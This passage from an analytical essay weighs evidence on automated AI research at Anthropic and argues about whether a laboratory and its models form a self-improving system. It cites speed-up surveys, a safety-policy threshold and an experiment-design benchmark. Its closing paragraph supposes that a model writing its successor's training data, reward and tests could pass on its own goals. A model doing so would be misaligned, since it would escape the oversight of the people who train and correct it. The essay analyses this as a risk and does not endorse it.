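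If the reported speed-up really rose from 4 to 12 within the year, the rise would have to have taken no more than about seven index points to meet the 15 percent threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how many points it took. Even seven points would not prove a yield above one, because the two speed-up figures come from different surveys of opinion and labour is only one input to research.

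Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this situation, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended filing that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. By then, Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had done so.

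Research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running, and many people expected humans to remain better at this. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions, and a fixed coding agent ran them. To make as much progress as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts, the model needed less than half as much computing. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

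The result weakens the argument that experiments will hold AI researchers back, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. But it covers eight tasks that people selected, and choosing experiments within a task differs from choosing which problems a laboratory should work on.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, fewer than outsiders usually estimated. This counts against the view that capabilities stall without ever larger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the argument about experiments.

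These records do not clearly support Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But METR's data cover one year at one company, where effort was also growing quickly. Growing effort hides diminishing returns, as it did for chips.

### Is the laboratory the "self"?

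In this evidence, Claude writes code, designs experiments and analyses results, and Anthropic uses that work to train a later Claude, not to retrain the model that did it. In the terms used for SEAL, AI is changing its successors' outer loop, including the optimizer, data, architecture and tests, which SEAL's model could not change. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey, writing that the gains from automated research compound "across systems, not within one".

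The arguments about growth do not require a single self. Good's machine designs other machines. Yudkowsky uses the word "agency" to include well-coordinated groups, and his working idea of self-improvement covers an AI that writes a successor or earns money for more computers. He warns that a definition is wrong for this purpose if it excludes a system that goes on to invent powerful technology. A laboratory and its models together therefore count as a self-improving system for these arguments.

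But a whole company qualifies too easily. In 2022, when people wrote nearly all of its code, Anthropic was already improving its own products and methods, as any chip maker does. If the whole company counts as the self, its improvement is self-improvement by definition, and Bostrom's crossover has no meaning because all the effort comes from inside. The useful boundary includes the models and the software they produce, and excludes the staff, chips and money. One can then ask how much of the effort the models supply, and whether their gains would continue to grow if the outside inputs stayed constant.

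By that test, AI has not closed the loop. People still choose the goals and directions, approve the training runs and buy the chips, and the best public calculation puts the yield below one. But that calculation uses figures from the spring, and the result might be different with METR's unredacted evidence.

Omohundro's argument is harder to apply to a laboratory. It assumes something that has goals and judges changes by them, whereas a laboratory consists of people who disagree, several models, and a company with commercial interests. The argument would be relevant to the models if they had preferences about their successors. A model that helps write the next model's training data, reward and tests would have more ways to pass on its goals than a model that edits its own weights, and it could use them without understanding any weights.
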